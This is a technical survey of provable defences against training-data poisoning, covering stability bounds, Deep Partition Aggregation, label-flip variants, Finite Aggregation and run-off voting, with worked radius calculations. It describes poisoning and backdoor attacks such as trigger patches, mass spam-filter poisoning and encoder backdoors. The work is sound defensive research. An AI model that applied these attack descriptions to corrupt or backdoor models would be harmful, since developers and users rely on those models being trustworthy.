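# Certified robustness to training-data poisoning through stability and partition aggregation

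## What a poisoning certificate guarantees and how stability provides it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts, deletes or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. A poisoning certificate is a proof that tampering with up to a stated number of examples cannot change the model's prediction on a particular input. Most such proofs rely on stability, a bound on how much one training example can change the learner's output. If each example can shift the output only slightly, a few examples cannot shift it enough to change the prediction.

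An outsider can influence a spam filter's training data without breaking into the system, because the filter keeps learning from the mail it receives and anyone can send mail. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attackers made several large-scale attempts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. They sent millions of emails, hoping to shift the classifier so that other malicious messages would pass undetected.

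Some poisoning attacks aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy. One early attack that NIST describes trained spam filters on spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, which made them block legitimate mail. Developers usually notice such damage because the standard performance figures drop. A targeted attack is harder to notice because it changes the prediction only on a few clean inputs that the attacker has chosen. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) notes that a backdoor attacker must also add the trigger to the input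 at test time, whereas targeted attacks and attacks on overall accuracy alter only the training data.

The obvious defence is to find and remove the bad examples. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang argued in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that testing such a filter against known attacks gives limited assurance, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless and a cleverer one may exist. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) confirmed the concern about testing for filters of this kind.

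### The certificate and its measures

Write f(D, x) for the label that a learning procedure gives to input x after training on the data set D. A pointwise certificate of radius r is a proof that

f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every data set D′ that differs from D by at most r changes.

The changed examples may be anything, and the attacker may know the data, the algorithm and the certificate. The definition requires f to be a deterministic function of the data set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, therefore sort the training examples and fix the random seeds before training, so that the same data always yields the same network.

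The certified radius of x is the largest r that the proof covers, and it varies from input to input. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. The median certified radius is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Suppose a model gets eight of ten test inputs right, and those eight have radii 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 9, 12 and 20. Its certified accuracy at r = 0 is 80%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. It falls to 50% at r = 5 and 40% at r = 6, so the median certified radius is 5.

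On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi reached a median certified radius of 9 with an ordinary accuracy of 70.16%. On MNIST, a much easier set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they reached a median certified radius of 509 with an ordinary accuracy of 93.36%. One of their CIFAR-10 configurations has no median certified radius because its ordinary accuracy was only 44.52%, so its certified accuracy is below one half even at radius zero.

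Certified accuracy at r allows the attacker to choose a different set of r changes for each test input, but a real attacker has to settle on a single poisoned data set. Certified accuracy, though built from pointwise certificates, is therefore a lower bound on the model's overall accuracy on the test set under any single attack of size r. A certificate for a clean photograph does not carry over to the same photograph with a backdoor patch, because the patched version is a different input.

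Guarantees on average accuracy work differently. Steinhardt and colleagues used the word "certified" for a ceiling on a model's average loss, loss being the numerical penalty for a bad prediction. In their setting there are n clean examples, and the attacker adds εn more. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region F, for instance points too far from the centre of their class, and fits a linear classifier to what remains. For a suitably regularised model the average loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data. Loss is never negative, so including the poisoned points can only raise the total, and since the learner minimises that total, any fixed model θ supplies an upper limit:

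worst-case loss ≲ (1/n) · L(θ; clean data) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum over points (x, y) in F.

In the second term, all the poisoned points sit at the most damaging spot that the filter allows. Searching over θ tightens the limit, but the limit remains approximate because it assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes nothing important from the clean data.

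With a filter that knew the true class centres, the upper bound on the error rate was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even when the added poison equalled 30% of the clean data (about 3,900 examples for the digits). A corpus of 25,000 reviews was much more vulnerable, with 3% added poison, or about 750 reviews, raising the error from 12% to 23%. A real defender doesn't know the true centres, and when the filter had to estimate them from the poisoned data, the attack on the digits raised the error to 40%.

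A ceiling of 7% still lets the attacker choose which inputs make up the 7%, so it guarantees nothing about any particular file. Jia, Cao and Gong noted in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that the method cannot certify that the label of a given test example stays the same. The method also has to run on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offered it for assessing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. Their proof also needs a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

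### How to count changes

The meaning of "at most r changes" depends on what counts as one change. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, which is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one training set into the other. Altering an image or its label counts as two changes, because it deletes the old example and inserts a new one. Jia and colleagues use max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications needed to turn D into D′, so the same alteration counts as one. If D′ differs from D by a insertions and d deletions, the symmetric difference is a + d and Jia and colleagues' count is the larger of a and d.

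| Change to a training set of 100 examples | Symmetric difference | Count of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Insert 5 and delete 2 | 7 | 5 |

A radius of R in the symmetric difference thus guarantees only R/2, rounded down, in the count of Jia and colleagues. The median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 covers nine inserted images but only four replaced ones. A radius of r in their count guarantees the full r in the symmetric difference, since any set within r by the symmetric difference is also within r by their count.

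Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measure the distance between data sets by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ, though their framework also handles added and removed examples. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), the adversary may corrupt existing examples but not insert or delete any. A guarantee against corrupted examples alone does not by itself cover a spammer who adds emails to the training data. Additions are arguably the more realistic threat. Steinhardt and colleagues observed that systems constantly take in new data, while an attacker would first have to compromise the system to change stored data.

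Certificates against label flipping, where the attacker changes only the labels of existing examples, usually count each flip as one. Their radii are much larger. Levine and Feizi report a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with a variant of their method that assumes the images are unaltered, which is not directly comparable to the 9 for arbitrary insertions and deletions. Below, an edit means one insertion or one deletion.

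### From stability to a certificate

Learning theorists studied stability for a different purpose, to show that a model's error on its training data is close to its error on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the classical definition. A learning algorithm A has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every example i in it and every test example z,

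|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)| ≤ β,

where A_S is the model that A learns from S, and S∖i is S without example i. Replacing an example is a removal followed by an insertion, so it can change the loss by at most 2β.

They also defined a weaker property, hypothesis stability, which bounds only the average change in loss over random training sets and random test examples. This average can be tiny even for a learner that is easy to attack, because attackers don't choose their examples at random. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, copies the label of the training example closest to the input. By a symmetry argument that Bousquet and Elisseeff mention, removing one of m training examples changes its prediction on a random input with probability at most 1/m, or 1 in 50,000 for a data set the size of CIFAR-10. But an attacker can set its prediction on a target input to a wrong label by inserting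 one copy of that input with that label, provided the target is not already in the training set.

Uniform stability is a worst-case guarantee, but it bounds the change in loss, and a small change in loss can still flip a close decision. Measuring loss only as right or wrong does not help, because β must then be 0 or 1, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, and β = 0 means that the algorithm returns the same function whatever the data. They instead use "classification stability", which bounds the change in the real-valued score behind the label, at every input, when one training example is removed.

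The same move, with one score per class, produces a certificate. Let s_j(D, x) be the score of class j at input x after training on D, and let the model predict the class with the highest score. Suppose one edit moves any class score by at most b, whatever the data set and whatever the edit. An attacker who makes r edits leads the data through a chain of sets D = D₀, D₁, …, D_r = D′, each one edit from the last. Every step moves each score by at most b, so over the whole chain no score moves by more than rb. At worst the winning class loses rb while the runner-up gains rb, and the gap between them narrows by 2rb. Call the original gap the margin. The prediction survives whenever

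2rb < margin.

If b = 0.02 and the margin is 0.40, each edit can close at most 0.04 of the gap. Nine edits close at most 0.36 and leave the winner ahead by at least 0.04. Ten could close the gap and produce a tie, so the certified radius is 9. If the attacker replaces examples instead of inserting them, each replacement uses two edits, and the guarantee covers four replacements.

The bound b has to hold at every data set along the chain, including those the attacker has already poisoned. If a developer deletes each training example in turn, retrains, and finds that no score moves by more than 0.02, the test covers only the first edit. The second might change a score far more. Certificates therefore rely on a property of the learning procedure rather than experiments on one data set. For example, if 50 models each learn from a separate fiftieth of the data and the score of a class is its share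 of the vote, then b = 0.02, because an edit affects only one model. Differentially private training instead limits the influence of each example by adding noise.

Some ordinary learners are stable enough without any such construction. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that may work on transformed features, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that removing one example changes the score by at most κ²/(2λm). Here κ bounds the length of any feature vector, λ is the weight of the regularisation term that penalises complicated solutions, and m is the number of examples. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.005. The sign of the score decides the label, so an input with a score of 0.1 keeps its label through 19 edits. This assumes that the features do not depend on the training data, that inserted examples also respect κ, and that each example keeps the weight 1/m in the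 objective as others are added or removed. Reducing λ to 0.0001 fits the data more closely but raises the bound to 0.5, which is too large to certify that input against even one edit. Bousquet and Elisseeff describe this trade-off as general, because a stable algorithm must do something other than simply minimise training error and must accept a fair number of mistakes on its training data. Their proof of the bound also requires a convex loss, so it does not extend to ordinary deep networks.

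### What a radius leaves open

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under limited changes to the training data. A model that labels every image "cat" regardless of its training data has an unlimited radius but is useless. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, and readers have reason to be suspicious of a radius reported without an accuracy figure.

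A radius is also only a lower bound on the number of changes an attack needs. When the radius is 9, an attack may need ten edits or several hundred. Sosnin and colleagues borrow two terms from formal verification to describe this. A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Practical poisoning certificates are sound but generally incomplete, so an attack that exceeds the radius may still fail.

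Closing the gap takes a lot of computation even for toy problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, any bound it proves is a certificate, and the answer is exact when the attack reaches the bound. On a synthetic two-class problem with 100 training points and a linear model, the solver reached an exact answer within the one-hour limit only for fewer than six flipped labels. Earlier, looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all the settings tested, which gives some idea of how far a sound bound can fall below the true worst-case accuracy.

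A certificate can be computed on data that already contains poison and still be valid. Let U be the data the developer has, and T the clean set the developer would have had without the attack. Training on U gives a prediction f(U, x) for an input x and a radius R, and the proof guarantees the same prediction for every data set within R edits of U. The proof does not assume that U is clean; Levine and Feizi's theorem, for example, holds for any training set. Because distance is symmetric, if the attacker made p edits to get from T to U, then p edits lead back to T. So whenever p ≤ R, the proof covers T, and f(T, x) = f(U, x), meaning that the poisoned model gives the same prediction for x as the clean model would have.

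If six of the examples in U are poison and the radius at x is 9, deleting those six recovers T, so training on T would give the same prediction at x. The developer doesn't need to know which six are poison, but does need grounds to believe that there are no more than nine, and the certificate can't provide them. Suppose that 40 inserted examples have each switched a different model in a 50-model vote to the same wrong class, and that the other ten models still give the right answer. The wrong class now leads by 0.60 of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of 14. That certificate is valid, since no 14 edits to U would change the prediction, but it doesn't rule out the attack, because recovering the clean set takes 40 edits.

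## Voting over disjoint partitions of the training data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, takes a vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data, such as 50 models each trained on a separate fiftieth. An edit to the training data can change only one vote, so DPA yields a certificate without any knowledge of how the models learn. This means the models can be deep neural networks.

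### The algorithm

The developer picks the number of models, k, and a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. DPA then runs as follows:

1. Compute h(t) for every training example t, divide by k, and put t into the partition whose number is the remainder.
2. Sort the examples within each partition.
3. Set the random seed for each partition to the partition's own number.
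4. Train one base classifier on each partition, independently of the others.
5. To classify an input x, run all k base classifiers on it and predict the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the smaller index wins.

For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, so the sum can be anything up to 783,360. With k = 50, an image with a sum of 391,727 goes into partition 27, because 391,727 = 7,834 × 50 + 27. Because the sums vary over a range much larger than k, the remainders spread fairly evenly and the partitions are roughly equal in size.

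Sorting fixes the order of a network's training examples, and the seed fixes its random numbers, such as the starting weights. The proof would also hold with one seed for all partitions, but the models then tend to make the same mistakes, possibly because the seed also controls how the training images are cropped. On MNIST with k = 1,200, a shared seed lowered the vote's accuracy from 95.85% to 95.33%.

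The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that each example stays in its partition whatever the attacker does to the others. If the developer instead sorted the training set and assigned examples to partitions in turn, the partition sizes would differ by at most one example. But an attacker could then insert a single image that sorts to the front, which would move every other image along by one partition and change all k models.

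In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) state a slightly looser form of the condition for data of any kind. An item's partition may depend on the item itself and on data known to be clean, but not on any other item that the attacker might have touched. They work with graphs and assume that the attacker can add or remove edges but not alter the features of the nodes, so they can assign each edge to a partition by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects.

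An attacker can compute pixel sums too, and can place a poisoned image in any partition by brightening a few pixels. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof already covers an attacker who poisons whichever partitions help the attack most.

### The theorem and its proof

Write n_c for the number of base classifiers that vote for class c on the input x, and let c be the winning class. Define

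r(x) = ⌊ ( n_c − max [ n_c′ + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other classes c′, the term 1(c′ < c) equals 1 if c′ has a smaller index than c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The theorem of Levine and Feizi is that DPA gives x the same label for every training set within r(x) insertions and deletions of the original. In other words, the radius is half the vote margin, rounded down, after crediting one extra vote to any rival that would win a tie.

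To prove it, take any training set D′ that differs from D by at most r = r(x) edits. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one partition, and no other example moves, so at most r partitions differ between D and D′. Every other partition has the same contents as before. Since training is deterministic, it produces the same base classifier as before, which casts the same vote on x. So at most r votes change. The winner c keeps at least n_c − r votes, and a rival c′ ends with at most n_c′ + r. Class c still beats c′ if

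n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + 1(c′ < c),

which is the same as 2r ≤ n_c − n_c′ − 1(c′ < c). The definition of r(x) guarantees this for every rival, so the prediction is still c.

Suppose 31 of k = 50 votes go to class 3, 12 go to class 1, and the other 7 are scattered. Class 1 would win a tie against class 3, so it counts as having 13 votes, and the radius is (31 − 13)/2 = 9. If nine edits each turn a class 3 vote into a class 1 vote, class 3 still wins 22 to 21, but a tenth edit could make it 21 to 22. The certificate therefore covers nine inserted images or four replaced ones, since each replacement counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

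The tie rule made no difference there because the gap of 19 votes was odd. If class 1 had received 13 votes, nine edits could produce a tie at 22, which class 1 would win, so the radius would be only 8. If the rival with 13 votes were class 5 instead, class 3 would win the tie and the radius would be 9. A deterministic tie rule can therefore give a radius one larger than treating every tie as a loss.

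The proof limits the number of partitions that change, which can be much smaller than the number of edits. A thousand inserted images with the same pixel sum all land in one partition, so they can change only one vote. A flipped label counts as two edits in the symmetric difference, but it affects only one partition because the pixel sum ignores the label and the image stays where it was. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine flipped labels, rather than the four we would get by counting each flip as two edits.

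In another respect, the proof is very pessimistic because it assumes that one edit can make any base classifier predict whatever class the attacker wants, even if the classifier has learned from a thousand other images. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) identify this assumption as the reason such certificates are overly conservative, and obtain larger radii by using knowledge of the learner.

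The radius is largest in a unanimous vote, where n_c = k and every rival has zero votes, and even then the formula gives at most k/2. This is also the true limit for an attacker who can change one model's vote with each edit, since switching more than half of the models to a single rival always changes the winner. With 50 models and classes numbered from 0, the largest possible radius is 25 for class 0 and 24 for every other class, because a class with a smaller index would win a 25–25 tie. A radius of 500 requires at least 1,000 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. For this reason, Gosch and colleagues argue for making k as large as the training set allows.

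### Results for arbitrary insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their 2020 results are the baseline for later voting schemes, several of which certify larger radii.

| Data set | k | Images per model (approx.) | Median certified radius | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of a base classifier |
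|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 780 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 390 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The 3,000 MNIST models each learned from about 20 digits, or two per class, and were wrong half the time. Their vote was still right on 93.36% of the test images, because the correct votes for an image all go to one class while the wrong votes are spread over the other nine. Voting helps more when the models' errors are less correlated. Levine and Feizi point out that if the errors were uncorrelated, models that are right more than half the time would produce an almost perfect vote, but if the errors were perfectly correlated, voting would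 not improve accuracy at all.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions k from 50 to 250 raises the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowers the median radius from 9 to 5. A radius of 9 with 50 models requires a lead of at least 18 votes, or 36% of the total, while a radius of 5 with 250 models requires at least 10 votes, or 4%. With the larger k, each model trained on 200 images instead of 1,000, and average model accuracy fell from 56.39% to 35.17%. At k = 1,000, there is no median radius.

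On traffic signs, the same collapse occurs when k only doubles. Going from k = 50 to k = 100 left each model with an average of nine images per class, and the median radius fell from 20 to 4. Lighting seems to explain part of this, because the photographs vary a lot in brightness and a model with nine images of a sign may have no dark example of it. When Levine and Feizi evened out the brightness before training, the median at k = 50 rose from 20 to 23, and the improvement at k = 100 was much larger. The amount of data a learner needs limits certified radii in general, not just in these experiments.

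The medians are small compared with the training sets. The 509 edits on MNIST are 0.85% of the data, the 20 on GTSRB are 0.05%, and the 9 on CIFAR-10 are 0.018%.

Training many models takes relatively little computation because each example is used to train only one of them. A CIFAR-10 model at k = 50 took about a minute and a half on one GPU, so all 50 took about 75 minutes. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours in total, mostly because each run has some fixed overhead, but they can train in parallel. The added computation is greater at prediction time, when every input must go through k networks instead of one.

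### Label flips and trusted images

If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can use all the images, and only the labels need to be partitioned. Levine and Feizi call this version Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), after semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has many examples but labels for only a few.

SS-DPA sorts all the images without regard to their labels and assigns them in turn to the k partitions. This method would invalidate DPA's proof, but it works for SS-DPA because a label flip cannot change any image's place in the order. It also makes the partitions equal in size. On MNIST with k = 3,000, the median radius was 645 flips with this method and 606 with the hash. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to diminishing returns. A model loses more accuracy from having ten fewer examples than it gains from having ten more, so uneven partitions lower average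 accuracy.

A network then learns features from all the images without labels, and every base classifier uses these features and the labels in its own partition. For MNIST, the features came from RotNet, which trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. For the other two data sets, they came from SimCLR, which trains a network to match distorted versions of the same image. This stage runs only once, and with SimCLR the base classifiers can be simple linear models.

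The formula for the radius is the same as before, but the radius now counts label flips. A flip changes one label in one partition and doesn't affect the images, the features or how the data is partitioned, so it can change at most one vote. The rest of the proof still applies.

| Data set | k | Median certified radius (flips) | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of a base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
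| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.62% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 25 | 97.09% | 96.35% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

On CIFAR-10 at k = 1,000, a base classifier has 50 labelled images in both versions, but the shared features raise its accuracy from 23.20% to 75.83%. Larger values of k therefore continue to help, and the median rises to 392 flips, more than twice the 175 that an earlier method based on random label noise achieved. On MNIST the features add much less (645 flips, compared with 509 edits for DPA), perhaps because a network can learn a fair amount about digits from very few examples.

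The medians of 25 are slightly higher than the theorem allows. With 50 models, only images of class 0 can have a radius of 25, so the median over all classes must be lower. Levine and Feizi describe the median as the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%, and they may have reported the first size at which it was below 50%. If so, their other medians could also be one too high, which would hardly matter for 392 or 645 but would matter a little for the 9 on CIFAR-10.

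In an extreme case of relying on trusted images, Levine and Feizi gave each of 13,007 base classifiers a single label for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They first sorted the images into two clusters by similarity, without using any labels. Each base classifier then applies its label to the whole cluster containing its image and the opposite label to the other cluster, so the labels only determine which cluster is the 1s and which is the 7s. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, and each of those predictions had a certified radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. From the formula, this radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. The method depends on the two digits falling into separate clusters without labels, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on harder problems.

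SS-DPA's guarantee fails if the attacker can alter even one image, because the shared features depend on every image and a change to them reaches all k models. CorruptEncoder, one of the attacks reviewed in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), poisons a small portion of the images to implant a backdoor in a network that learns from unlabelled data. SS-DPA therefore suits a developer who took the photographs in-house and hired outsiders to label them, but not one who collected the photographs from the web.

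### What voids the proof in practice

DPA's proof assumes that an edit to the training data affects only the model trained on the edited partition, and that retraining on an unchanged partition produces the same model, but ordinary machine-learning code violates both assumptions.

Normalization can easily break the guarantee. Before training, developers usually rescale the pixel values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If they compute these constants from the whole training set, an inserted image changes the inputs of all k models. Levine and Feizi found this mistake in the code they built on, which used constants from the full data set even when it trained on a small subset, and they corrected it by computing the constants separately for each partition. On CIFAR-10, one image shifts the mean by at most about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 255. This would probably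 not alter a single vote, but the proof no longer rules out a change to all of them, so the certified radius drops to zero.

Features learned from the whole untrusted set break the proof in the same way, and they are more dangerous in practice because they shape the models much more than rescaling does. The shared features of SS-DPA therefore invalidate a certificate against inserted images. Other steps that use all the data at once cause the same problem. If the developer removes near-duplicates before partitioning, an inserted image might cause the removal of others from several partitions. If the developer tunes the learning rate on a held-out part of the untrusted data, an edit to that part can change the training of every model. Each such step has to run within a single partition or use data known to be clean. The general theorem of Gosch and colleagues allows every base classifier to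 share clean data, so features from a trusted outside source do not break the proof.

The second requirement is that each model be deterministic, meaning that the same training set and input always give the same prediction. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), which adapts DPA to numerical predictions, requires nothing else of the individual models. Without determinism, a model can change its vote even when its partition is unchanged, so the proof can no longer limit the number of changed votes.

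Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that training gives the same result each time. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the deep-learning library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds can give different results on different platforms or PyTorch releases. Results can vary even on one machine. One optional feature times several methods of computing a convolution, an operation used in image networks, and keeps the fastest, so random variation in the timing can change the choice from run to run. Some fast routines for training attention layers, which are standard in language models, are also nondeterministic by default.

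The cause is usually rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits of their sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of pieces and may combine them in a different order each time. Over many training steps, these small differences can grow until the finished networks disagree on some inputs.

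In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism (the same result on every run on the same machine) from bitwise reproducibility (exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware). They needed the stronger property, reproducibility, so that outsiders could recheck a language model's training on their own computers. Determinism is enough for a poisoning certificate, because the proof compares the model the developer trained with the one the developer would have trained on other data with the same machine and software. An auditor recomputing the votes on different hardware would need reproducibility.

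If a developer has several kinds of GPU and a scheduler sends each training job to whichever GPU is free, an inserted example could make one job run longer and push later jobs onto different hardware. Models trained on untouched partitions could then change. Assigning each partition to a particular kind of GPU in advance avoids this.

A change to one partition can also affect the models trained on other partitions through the random number generator. If the program sets a seed once and then trains the k models one after another, an extra image in the first partition uses additional random numbers, for instance to decide how to crop it, and every later model then receives different ones. Resetting the seed at the start of each partition, as Levine and Feizi do, prevents this. The hash must also stay the same between runs, but Python's built-in hash function gives different values for the same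 text each time the program starts. Donaghy and colleagues ran into this problem when shuffling their training data and used SHA-256 instead.

PyTorch has a setting that makes it use deterministic methods wherever they exist and raise an error for operations known to lack one, though it usually runs slower as a result. The developer can also train on a few partitions twice and compare the resulting networks bit for bit. A mismatch shows that the certificate is invalid, but a match is only weak evidence that it holds, since a rare timing difference may not show up in two runs.

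## Larger certificates from overlapping subsets, run-off votes and knowledge of the learner

DPA's certificate assumes that every edit switches a vote from the winning class to its strongest rival, which few real edits could do. Later methods certify larger radii by working out more precisely what an edit can do. Most keep DPA's hash, deterministic training and vote.

### Finite Aggregation

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) modifies DPA so that each example helps to train several models instead of one. The developer chooses k, as before, and a second number d. A hash divides the examples into kd small partitions. A fixed rule then copies each partition into d of the kd training subsets, and each subset receives d partitions. One base classifier trains on each subset, and all kd classifiers vote.

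Each classifier is still trained on about 1/k of the data, and each example is still used by 1/k of the classifiers. With d = 1, the method is DPA. With larger d, the developer can bound the damage more tightly by using knowledge of which classifiers share an example and how each of them voted.

Suppose an attacker wants class c′ to overtake the winner c on some input. An edit in partition j can change only the d classifiers that use partition j. A classifier that voted for c closes the gap by two votes if it switches to c′. One that voted for a third class closes it by one, and one that already voted for c′ closes it by nothing. The most damage that an edit in partition j can do is therefore

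w_j = Σ (1 + 1[i votes for c] − 1[i votes for c′]),

where the sum runs over the d classifiers i that use partition j. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is that the prediction survives any r edits if, for every rival c′,

the sum of the r largest w_j ≤ n_c − n_c′ − 1(c′ < c).

The bound holds because the edits touch at most r partitions, so their total damage is at most that of the r most damaging partitions. If two of these partitions share a classifier, it is included twice in the sum, which only makes the bound more conservative. No w_j can exceed 2d, and replacing every w_j with 2d gives DPA's condition, so for the same shares of the vote the new radius is never smaller than DPA's.

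With k = 3 and d = 3, nine classifiers learn from nine overlapping subsets. In this simplified example, partition j goes to subsets j, j + 1 and j + 2, counting from 0 and starting again at 0 after 8. (Wang and colleagues choose the offsets with a seeded random generator.) Suppose classifier 0 votes "dog", classifier 3 "bird", classifier 6 "deer" and the other six "cat". Every partition reaches two classifiers that voted "cat" and one that did not. Switching a "cat" vote to a rival closes the gap between them by 2, and switching any other vote closes it by at most 1, so one edit can close the gap by at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The gap is 6 − 1 = 5, so one edit can at most produce a 4–4 tie. If "cat" has the smallest index, it wins the tie and the radius is 1. If the bound did not take into account how the three affected classifiers had voted, it would have to allow for one edit closing the gap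 by 6, and the radius would be 0. DPA with three models, two of them voting "cat", would also have a radius of 0.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at r = 10 rose from 46.44% under DPA to 50.31%, which raised the median certified radius from 9 to at least 10. The largest gains on the other data sets were 3.05 points on MNIST (k = 1,200, r = 300) and 4.77 points on traffic signs (k = 100, r = 15). Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, since each classifier trains on as much data as before.

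Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same set of classifiers, which isolates the effect of the theorem. For the 1,600 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the radius was larger for 37.92% of test images, by an average of 1.18 edits among those images. On MNIST with d = 32, it was larger for 58.01%, by an average of 17.91 edits.

The gain shrinks at large radii, to 0.57 points at r = 20 on CIFAR-10. An image with a radius near the maximum has an almost unanimous vote, so nearly every partition reaches d classifiers that all voted for the winner, and w_j is close to 2d. Traffic signs with k = 50 were an exception, with a gain of 3.34 points at r = 24, which Wang and colleagues attribute to ties. When 50 models vote, a tie rule worth one vote can decide whether a nearly unanimous prediction reaches a radius of 24, but the rule matters much less with 1,600 models.

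Finite Aggregation takes d times as much computation to train as DPA, because it has d times as many classifiers and each is trained on as much data as in DPA. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports training times on one GPU of about 3 hours for DPA and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Every prediction also requires running d times as many networks.

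### Run-Off Election

A plurality vote counts only each model's top class. If 31 of 50 models vote for class 3, 12 for class 1 and 7 for other classes, those 7 don't affect the margin between classes 3 and 1. But a neural network scores every class, so each of the 7 also scores one of these two above the other. Rezaei and colleagues use these scores in a second round of voting. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two classes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, and the class with more votes wins.

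Suppose that six of the seven models prefer class 3. Class 3 then wins the run-off 37 to 13, after leading the first round 31 to 12. The attacker now needs 12 edits to reach a 25–25 tie, which class 1 wins because it has the smaller index. The radius rises from 9 to 11, as long as the attacker cannot change the prediction in some other way with fewer than 12 edits.

The certificate has to rule out two events:

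1. The winner drops out in the first round, because two other classes both overtake it.
2. Another class reaches the second round and beats the winner there.

Let E₁ and E₂ be lower bounds on the number of edits each event requires. The prediction stays the same if the number of edits is smaller than both.

For the first event, an edit is most effective when it moves a vote from the winner to one of the two rivals, which closes that rival's gap by two votes and the other's by one. The best choice of rival at each step is not obvious, so Rezaei and colleagues use dynamic programming to compute the smallest number of edits, building up from smaller gaps. In the example, class 3 leads class 1 by 19 votes. If no other class has more than 2 votes, class 3 leads the next rival by at least 29. The two gaps total at least 48 votes and each edit closes at most 3, so elimination takes at least 16 edits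 and does not limit the radius.

Elimination matters more in a close three-way vote. If the winner has 20 votes and its two rivals have 15 each, four edits can leave it with 16 and each rival with 17. The original winner is then eliminated before the run-off, even if it would have easily beaten either rival there.

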